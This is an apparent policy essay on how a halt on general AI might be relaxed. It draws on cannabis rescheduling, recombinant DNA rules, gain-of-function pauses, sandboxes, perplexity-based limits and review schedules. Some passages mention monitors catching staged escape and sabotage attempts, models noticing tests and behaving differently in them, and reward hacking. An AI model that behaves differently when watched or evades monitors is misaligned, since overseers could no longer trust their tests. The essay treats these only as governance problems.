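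One trial shows how the restrictions delayed research. In 2011 the FDA cleared a study of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers waited until 2014 for the Public Health Service's approval, enrolled their first patient in 2017 and published the results in 2021. None of the three kinds of cannabis they tested did significantly better than the placebo in about 80 veterans, so the restrictions delayed a finding that favoured the DEA's view.

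Restrictions on research also change what a lack of evidence means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug works, and that only a drug that works can produce a convincing trial. If research is open, a working drug has a 90% chance of producing one within ten years. If research is restricted, the chance is 10%. After ten years without a convincing trial, the probability that the drug works is:

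- open research: 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%
- restricted research: 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

Ten years without a convincing trial would be strong evidence against the drug if researchers had been free to study it, but almost none if research had been restricted. An agency that restricts research and then cites the lack of studies is treating that lack as if research had been open.

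The British company GW Pharmaceuticals got round the problem by growing its own cannabis in England and extracting cannabidiol, a compound that does not make people high. The FDA approved the resulting epilepsy drug, Epidiolex, in June 2018, after trials with 516 patients. Three months later the DEA put it in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule. But GW could patent its purified product. Nobody had a similar reason to pay for large trials of a plant that anyone could grow, and this would have discouraged research even without Schedule I.

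### From the 2023 recommendation to the executive order

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a new review of cannabis's scheduling. On 29 August 2023 the health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, which also includes ketamine. The department replaced the DEA's five-part test with two questions: whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the medical use of cannabis under state law, and whether there was some credible scientific support for at least one use. For the first question, it counted more than 30,000 practitioners and six million registered patients.

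The department also found that cannabis had a lower potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II. Cannabis ranked near the bottom of the comparison drugs for overdose deaths and for emergency visits adjusted for the number of users, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine were usually near the top. Its withdrawal symptoms were about as severe as those of tobacco. In a 2022 survey, however, 30% of the people who used cannabis non-medically did so on at least 20 days a month.

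In April 2024 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow. In May the attorney general, Merrick Garland, rather than the head of the DEA, signed a proposed rule to move cannabis to Schedule III. It drew nearly 43,000 comments, about 70% of them in favour, according to Mondaq's *Law And Politics* (2026). A hearing opened in December 2024 and stalled the next month, when supporters of the change alleged that DEA officials had been working with its opponents.

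On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to complete the move. The following April he complained that officials were "slow-walking" it, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). Days later, on 23 April, the Justice Department (2026) announced that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, had moved part of the cannabis market to Schedule III with immediate effect and called a new hearing on the rest.

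Blanche used a clause in the Act that lets the attorney general put a drug in whichever schedule he thinks best carries out a treaty, without the usual findings or procedures. Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026), a court challenge to the order, reproduces its text. In the order, Blanche argued that the 1977 ruling was no obstacle because the health department had already given its evaluation in 2023.

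### The position in December 2026

FDA-approved cannabis products and cannabis covered by a state medical licence are now in Schedule III. All other cannabis, including recreational cannabis, remains in Schedule I and illegal under federal law, even in the 24 states that have ended some of their own penalties for recreational use.

The hearing on moving the rest of cannabis out of Schedule I ran from 29 June to 15 July 2026. The DEA's rules admit only people whom the proposed rule would harm, and all seven participants it approved opposed the change, although some supporters had qualified under the same definition in 2024. According to *DEA Will Back Cannabis' Medical Utility In Historic Hearing* (Reisman, 2026), the DEA itself argued for the change and presented testimony that cannabis has an accepted medical use.

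Government auditors then criticised gaps in how the DEA and the FDA schedule drugs. The judge, Derek Julius, refused to reopen the hearing to examine their report but allowed further written arguments (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November and that Julius had not yet made his recommendation. A decision may come by the end of the year. The recommendation will not bind the government, and the losing side can go to court.

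Those challenging the April order in court include Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which opposes legalisation; a drug-testing trade association; and the states of Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana. The D.C. appeals court declined to suspend the order while it considers the case. The two sides have proposed a deadline of 19 February 2027 for final briefs, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026), so a ruling is probably many months away.

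The DEA has applied the order narrowly. By 30 October it had registered about 900 businesses in seven states that allow only medical cannabis. According to Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026), it has also moved to refuse applicants in six other states and Washington, D.C., most of which also allow recreational sales, because it says their medical programmes do not comply with the order. On 25 November the appeals court temporarily blocked part of the agency's guidance, which forbade businesses that had applied on time from trading with those that had not. The court has not decided whether the guidance is lawful, according to National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026).

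### Why the restriction lasted

The record partly supports the theory that the DEA was protecting its own role. The agency overruled its own judges in 1989 and 2009, and it took years to answer petitions. But the health department, which had no ban to enforce, gave the same advice three times, although that advice was not fully independent because the department was applying the DEA's test. The DEA also argued for loosening the ban in 2026, which fits the theory badly if the theory is that an agency always defends its bans. As with the Civil Aeronautics Board under Alfred Kahn, the agency's position changed when a president wanted it to.

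The health department advised Schedule I in 2015 and Schedule III in 2023. A change in the legal test explains this shift better than the growth of state medical programmes, since about half the states already had one when the DEA refused the last petitions in 2016. Under the new test, doctors' experience counted towards accepted medical use, and the department no longer required large trials to prove that the drug worked. Opponents attacked the new test at the 2026 hearing, and a DEA lawyer replied that they could not use the hearing to challenge it, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. Their objection has some merit, because a state legislature can now help to create the medical acceptance that federal regulators then find.

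Congress never defined "accepted medical use", so the DEA was free to write the five-part test itself, and the courts let it stand. The test was very useful for keeping cannabis in Schedule I, but an official who simply believed in rigorous evidence might have chosen the same one, so it is hard to tell how far the agency's interest shaped it.

Treaty obligations explain much less. They required the United States to control cannabis and ruled out legal recreational sales. But the treaty has its own schedules, which do not match the American ones, and Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that Schedule III would satisfy most of its requirements and that regulations could cover the rest. Officials cited the treaty to refuse the first petition in 1972, and in 2026 Blanche used the treaty clause to relax the ban without a hearing.

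Public opinion does not explain the refusals either. In Gallup polls, support for legalising cannabis rose from 12% in 1969 to a majority by 2013, with support for medical use higher still, yet the DEA refused two more petitions in 2016. Opinion probably did more to bring about the eventual change. Forty states now have medical programmes, and since the 2015 budget Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct them. Both Biden and Trump could then back moving cannabis to Schedule III without much political risk.

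### The DEA's case

The evidence was thin for much of this period. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found substantial evidence that cannabis or related drugs help with chronic pain in adults, chemotherapy nausea and some symptoms of multiple sclerosis. For nausea and multiple sclerosis, that evidence came mainly from drugs taken by mouth, not smoked cannabis. The plant also varies in strength and is far harder to standardise chemically than a single compound.

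The DEA rescheduled related drugs when there was good evidence for them. It moved a synthetic form of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, to Schedule II in 1986, the year after the FDA approved it, and it rescheduled Epidiolex quickly. If it had accepted testimony instead of trials for cannabis, makers of other drugs could have asked for the same treatment.

At the signing of the executive order, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who supports the 2026 change, called the evidence "anecdotal" and "hypothetical because we have not been able to do scientific studies". MMJ International Holdings' *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026) quotes the remark from the official transcript. The company is suing over the order and has spent money on taking a cannabis drug through FDA trials, so it would lose if state-licensed sellers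 could skip them. But the remark also supports rescheduling, because Kennedy blamed the weak evidence on the restrictions.

The DEA's five-part test was a defensible standard for deciding whether to approve a medicine, but a poor one for deciding how severely to restrict a drug, especially while the agency controlled the supply of cannabis that researchers needed to meet it. The test and the limits on supply probably explain the refusals between 1992 and 2016 better than either hostility to cannabis or weak evidence alone.

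### Which lessons apply to general AI

A ban on general AI could easily create its own circular problem. If legislators would lift the ban only after researchers proved general AI safe, but the ban stopped researchers from building anything they could test, the proof might never come. Legislators might then treat the lack of proof as evidence of danger, although the earlier calculation shows it would be weak evidence. To avoid this, the law would have to specify what research it permits and where researchers would get the models and chips to do it.

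The history of "accepted medical use" also shows that the meaning of an undefined term can change while the law stays the same. If a law ended an AI halt when systems were "controllable", the enforcement agency could choose a strict test, and a later administration could replace it with a looser one.

Cannabis left Schedule I largely because people broke or bypassed the federal ban. Millions of Americans used it while it was illegal, and states set up programmes whose doctors and patients the health department counted in 2023. A halt on general AI would probably produce no similar experience. States could not shelter AI developers as easily as cannabis dispensaries, because inspectors could find the chips. Evidence might come from countries outside the halt, but American regulators would have less access to it.

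The most important difference is the harm a mistake could do. Cannabis can cause addiction and is associated with psychosis, but the damage builds up person by person, and Congress could tighten the rules again if the move to Schedule III went badly. A trial with 80 volunteers puts 80 people at risk, but if Russell and others are right about loss of control, one test of a sufficiently capable AI system could endanger people who had no part in it. Regulators could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence for general AI than for cannabis, and could not solve the circular problem just by giving researchers whatever they wanted to study.

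Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about cannabis. Cannabis has become much stronger since the 1970s, but it is still the same species with the same main compounds, so a study from 1990 remains useful. Tests of an AI model may be of little use in assessing a successor built with different methods two years later. If regulators took nine years to decide a petition to end an AI halt, as the DEA did with the 2002 cannabis petition, the evidence would describe systems that developers no longer planned to build.

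## Waivers, pilots, sandboxes and rising limits

A ban on general AI could avoid the circular problem that helped keep cannabis in Schedule I if legislators let some people do part of what the ban forbids and recorded what happened.

| Device | Who is exempt | From what | For how long | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A named party that applies | One or more specific rules | A fixed term, often renewable | Often only whether that party caused harm |
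| Pilot | Participants in a trial that officials design | The rule under test | Until the trial ends | Whether changing the rule for everyone would work |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms admitted to a supervised programme | Some rules, or the penalties for breaking them | Months to a few years | How new products behave and where the rules are unclear |
| Rising limit | Everyone who stays below it | The ban itself | Until officials move the limit | Whether safeguards work at the present level |

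Ending a restriction depends mostly on what officials learn. A hospital with a waiver to use a forbidden AI system could treat its patients well for five years without producing any data about other hospitals. Waivers can also prolong a bad rule by placating its strongest opponents. The exception for field trials may have had this effect on Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops.

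### A staircase with four steps

Graduated relaxation lifts a restriction step by step. For example, a country that has halted work on any system more capable than today's best models might want to know whether slightly more capable ones would be safe.

| Step | What is allowed | Test for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed research | Three licensed laboratories each train one model on computers with no outside connection | Monitors catch 95% of the escape and sabotage attempts that outside testers stage, and a hired team fails to steal the models |
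| 2. Supervised work | The laboratories' staff use the models, but not to develop AI | 30,000 tasks without a serious incident |
| 3. Limited release | Approved hospitals, universities and firms use the models on the laboratories' servers | 300,000 tasks without a serious incident |
| 4. General release | Anybody can use the models on those servers | The limit rises, and step 1 begins for more capable models |

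A statistical rule of thumb helps set the size of each step. If n independent trials produce no incident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Passing step 2 therefore shows that serious incidents probably happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. At that rate, step 3 could still bring up to 30 serious incidents, or 300 if it covered 3 million tasks. The worse an incident could be, the smaller the increase between steps should be.

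The country also needs a rule for returning to an earlier step. After a serious incident, all the laboratories would return to the previous step within two days and stay there until an outside investigator had explained the cause and they had fixed it. An incident at step 1 would stop the training. The regulator should be able to enforce this rule without a vote, since a vote would give the companies time to lobby. But a laboratory that expects to be moved back would be tempted to hide an incident, so outside inspectors would need access to its records. If the regulator missed a deadline for judging a test, the laboratories would stay at their current step, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons.

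### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists used this approach to relax a restriction on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally have them. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

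The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. They also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and banned six classes of experiment.

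Researchers then studied whether the feared harm could happen. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12, the laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli. They concluded that inserting DNA into K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus, polyoma, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

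As evidence like this arrived, NIH relaxed the guidelines one class of experiment at a time. Revisions that took effect in January 1979 exempted several classes. In 1980 NIH moved most K-12 work to the lowest level of containment, and by 1982 it had exempted most of that work and replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. It rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary and still applies a revised version to institutions it funds.

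General AI would be harder to release from restrictions by class, because the E. coli strain K-12, like cannabis, stayed the same organism while the evidence built up, and scientists could test it for infection in mice. The people running the system also wanted the research to continue. Critics complained that scientists were regulating themselves, and in 1978 the health secretary added more members from outside science to NIH's advisory committee.

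### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The New York Times reported that the pause halted 21 projects and that NIH exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

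These exemptions kept particular projects going but did not test whether any class of experiment was safe. Officials relied instead on a risk assessment by a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The firm had only limited records of laboratory accidents, and it could compare the risks of different experiments better than it could estimate how large those risks were. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a review before it funded such work. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years, and critics said the definitions made it too easy to avoid.

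In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just the three groups of viruses in the earlier halt, and was to last until the White House science office replaced the existing policy. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

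NIH's 1976 guidelines divided the field into classes of experiments, so the agency could lift restrictions on each class separately. The 2014 and 2025 halts each covered one broad category, so scientists without exemptions had to wait for a decision on the whole category. They also had a harder problem than Berg's colleagues, because nobody can safely test whether an altered virus spreads among people. During an AI halt, tests for loss of control could be similarly hard to run safely.

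### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July extended it by a year. To use a sandbox, a company agrees on a testing plan with a regulator. If it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The regulator can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

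Companies can also test many high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, for six months plus one extension of up to six more. They need the national regulator's approval, which they can usually assume if they hear nothing within 30 days. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Neither route lets a company test a practice that the Act prohibits, so neither would show whether a prohibition should end. Spain, which started early, chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025 and later published compliance guides based on the work.

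US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that obstruct their products. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to respond, and the office could treat silence as consent. A waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Companies would have to report harm within 72 hours, and the office would advise Congress every year on which rules to change or repeal. The bill covers agency rules, so it probably would not exempt anyone from a ban that Congress wrote into law.

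Since January 2026, Texas has run a programme that lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without penalties under the state rules it waives. Participating companies report every quarter. The state cannot waive its core prohibitions, such as the one on AI intended to encourage self-harm.

Utah's AI office signs agreements with individual companies, usually for a year. One of the first covered ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office's study of such chatbots informed a 2025 state law that requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data.

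In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Controlled substances are excluded. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. If all 250 were correct, the regulator could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. That rate may be acceptable for a repeat prescription that a pharmacist also sees, but 250 correct results would be a very weak test for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

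### The British evidence

Finance has the longest record. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016 and received 146 applications in its first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. The authority reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. But it had picked promising firms and was evaluating its own programme.

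Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, in research for the Bank for International Settlements, compared firms in the sandbox with similar firms outside it. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. This is better evidence because firms entered at different times, so the researchers could compare those already admitted with those still waiting. It shows that the sandbox helped the firms, but not whether customers were better off or whether the regulator learned enough to change its rules for everybody else.

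### OpenAI's rising limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a rising limit for the most capable AI, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. The first threshold's criteria would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to hold back progress in the near term. Later, he thinks, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Tests could settle much of the question of whether a model is monitorable and aligned, but not how much smarter than people society should let AI become.

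OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a different kind of limit, a cap on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. An annual cap lets capability increase even if nobody has learned anything about safety, whereas the 2026 limit would rise only when developers had shown something about safety.

### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds on perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for several models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last two columns here follow from those losses, assuming natural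 logarithms.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the score have come with very large changes in ability, and Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone, though he did not say what that limit should be. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step notes it writes before answering.

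He concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss (0.08 out of 0.39). An equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained (0.08 out of 0.16). Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Pachocki's figures come from predicting OpenAI's own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify them. Companies divide text into tokens differently, too. A model with a loss of 0.80 on tokens averaging four bytes needs 0.29 bits to encode each byte of text, while one with a loss of 0.65 on three-byte tokens needs 0.31, so the second predicts the text less well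 despite its lower loss per token.

Microsoft got around this by measuring its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data with the same tokens. The model got 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that laboratories report bits per byte in future, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Kaplan's objections

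Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his own company's loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Press accounts of his essay, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report these objections:

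- **Loss misses later training.** Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. That second stage can greatly increase ability while barely changing the loss.
- **Companies could game the measure.** Once a number becomes a target, developers have a reason to improve the number instead of what it stands for.
- **A cap could make training less safe.** Developers might train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

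Kaplan's best evidence is OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the index scores itself, but Pachocki had already conceded that a loss limit has this weakness.

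The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, since Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would combine a capability index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors based inside the laboratories.

Such a standard would need a rule for combining the measures. If the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145, a rule that stopped models crossing either limit would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3, while a rule that stopped only models crossing both would have stopped neither.

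Kaplan's essay also weakens the case for compute thresholds. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They would fall below the threshold in S. 2938, the Senate bill on testing advanced systems, although some of them advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that the first stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of the computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that computation was then a reasonable guide to ability. It has become less reliable as developers have depended more on later stages of training.

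### Rules inside chips

Governments could also build rising limits into hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Countries could start with strict rules and loosen them through software updates. The paper also discusses giving updates a limited lifetime and keeping a baseline set of rules to fall back on. If looser rules expired without renewal, the chips could return to the stricter baseline, much as a law returns to its default when a temporary exception expires.

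The countries involved would have to trust the chips. To help with this, inspectors could test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested 1 in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Blocking large-scale training this way is more realistic than preventing model theft, because an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

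### Dangers that a small trial would miss

A trial can miss rare problems. If a model caused a serious incident once in a million tasks, there would be about a 74% chance that none appeared in the 300,000 tasks of step 3. After general release, at 100 million tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 100 incidents a day. Other harms appear only at a large scale. A trial in ten hospitals would reveal very little about how employment would change if every hospital used general AI.

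Models may also behave differently in a trial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at noticing signs of a test. In one of the company's studies, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice. Tests may therefore be good enough to rank models but still give the wrong incident rate, which a staircase of rising limits depends on.

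Using the same model at every step of the staircase would help, because each step would add evidence about one system. But it would be slow, and developers would want to replace the model before it reached step 4. Letting a successor skip steps would be risky, because forecasting what larger models can do remains difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* finds that this is true even for standard multiple-choice tests.

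### Models that cannot be recalled

Returning to an earlier step is possible only while the developer controls every copy of the model. A regulator can order a company to switch off its servers but cannot retrieve a stolen model, so the models stay on the laboratories' own machines during general release in step 4. Publishing a model for anyone to download would require a separate decision and much stronger evidence, because no rule could reverse it.

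A model could be stolen even at step 1. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of losing a model each year, three laboratories would have a 26% chance of at least one theft in five years, and ten would have a 64% chance. This is a good reason to keep the early steps small and to test security before ability. For a model that could cause a catastrophe on its own, it may be a good reason not to raise limits in steps until security is much better.

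### Privileged access

Admitting only three laboratories reduces the risk of theft but gives those three something valuable. The British results suggest that even a place in an ordinary sandbox makes it easier to raise money. Participants would have reason to ask for extensions, oppose new entrants and argue for stopping at the step they occupy. New York's medical-cannabis companies, for example, opposed new licences. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company could spend up to ten years building a business that depended on its waiver.

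Participants can also stretch the terms of an exemption. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop its successors does not apply to safety research. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research. The same work often serves both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

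A regulator could reduce the value of a place by reopening the competition for it at every step and publishing the test results so that rivals could learn from them. Participants should also have no advantage after general release, when other developers could apply for licences on the same terms. The laboratories would object that they had paid for early tests that competitors could use for free. To meet this objection, a government could pay for the tests itself, which would also make it easier to insist on seeing the results.

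## Designing an independent review of an AI restriction

Relaxing a restriction in steps works only if someone judges the results of each step. For a halt on general AI, a legislature would have to decide who the reviewers are, how often they report, what they may see, what question they answer, and what happens if they disagree or miss their deadline. Two AI laws already require yearly reviews, though both assign them to a government body.

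### Reviews already in AI law

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Under the Act's review clause (European Commission, *Article 112*), the Commission must assess once a year whether to amend that list and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first assessment, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. It adopted its report on 20 May 2026, and the delay did not affect the bans.

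The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for changing the list of banned practices. A harmful practice must fall outside the existing bans, and other EU law must leave a gap. Both conditions concern adding a ban. The Commission does have a test for removing items from its separate list of high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet extra requirements.

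The Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from the public, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database compiled largely from news stories. Most participating governments saw no need for changes, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody had yet enforced them. The Commission also noted this "lack of practical experience". It did find one likely gap, since no ban covered AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

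Amendments to the Act have since banned such systems from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review. The incident-database review probably had little influence on this, because lawmakers and governments were already pressing for the ban in March. An incident database also records only harm, not what people would have gained from a practice that the law forbids, so this method would be a poor way to find an obsolete ban.

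California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans but bans nothing. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" (currently a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations). The department must consult academics, industry and others, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definitions, but in the final version only the Legislature can, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

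Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is an obvious first problem for the department. But under the law, the department must also aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Counting operations meets both aims better than measuring ability, so the department may have good legal reasons to keep a threshold that misses some capable models.

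### How often to review

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The growth between two reviews is therefore:

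2^(months between reviews / doubling time in months)

If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it multiplies by 8 during a one-year gap between reviews and by 512 during a three-year gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. Eight times that is 128 hours, or about three working weeks. At 512 times, it is about 8,200 hours, or four working years, and the reviewer's last report would describe a very different technology.

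A halt would probably slow this growth. Developers could not train larger models or use each new model to help build the next, and they would have less revenue to spend on research. Some growth would continue as data and training methods improved. The table shows the growth between reviews at three speeds.

| Doubling time | Reviews 1 year apart | 3 years apart | 5 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
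| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | 32,768 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 181 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |

If a halt lengthened the doubling time to a year, a review every three years would keep up as well as a yearly review does when the doubling time is four months. But it is hard to know how fast the horizon is growing. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of growth at the four-month rate. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

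METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

The meaning of a longer time horizon is also unclear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose horizon is 512 times as long is therefore not necessarily 512 times as able or as dangerous. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are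 Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

These doubts could justify either longer or shorter intervals between reviews. A sensible compromise is to start with yearly reviews and let the legislature lengthen the interval once reviewers show that progress has slowed. Yearly reviews are expensive and can become routine, so in a quiet year the reviewers could publish a short update. The law should also limit how old the evidence can be. The Commission's incident data ended on 31 May 2025, almost a year before its report came out.

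### Finke's proposal: write the conditions later

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a treaty that capped training computation should be relaxed. He proposes four qualities that a good condition for relaxing it should have:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks whether the risks have really been dealt with, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell when it has been met.
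- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He ranks accuracy first and precedent last among four criteria that often conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but gives no information about risk, while progress in safety research is more informative but harder to verify.

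Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly covered what happens when one country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

He objects to fixed terms because developers can prepare for the end date, and everybody who wants to influence the renewal can concentrate their efforts on it. Even so, he recommends a fixed five-year term to work out conditions for relaxing the cap. A new organisation would propose these conditions, which would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is about the shortest time in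 which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started one.

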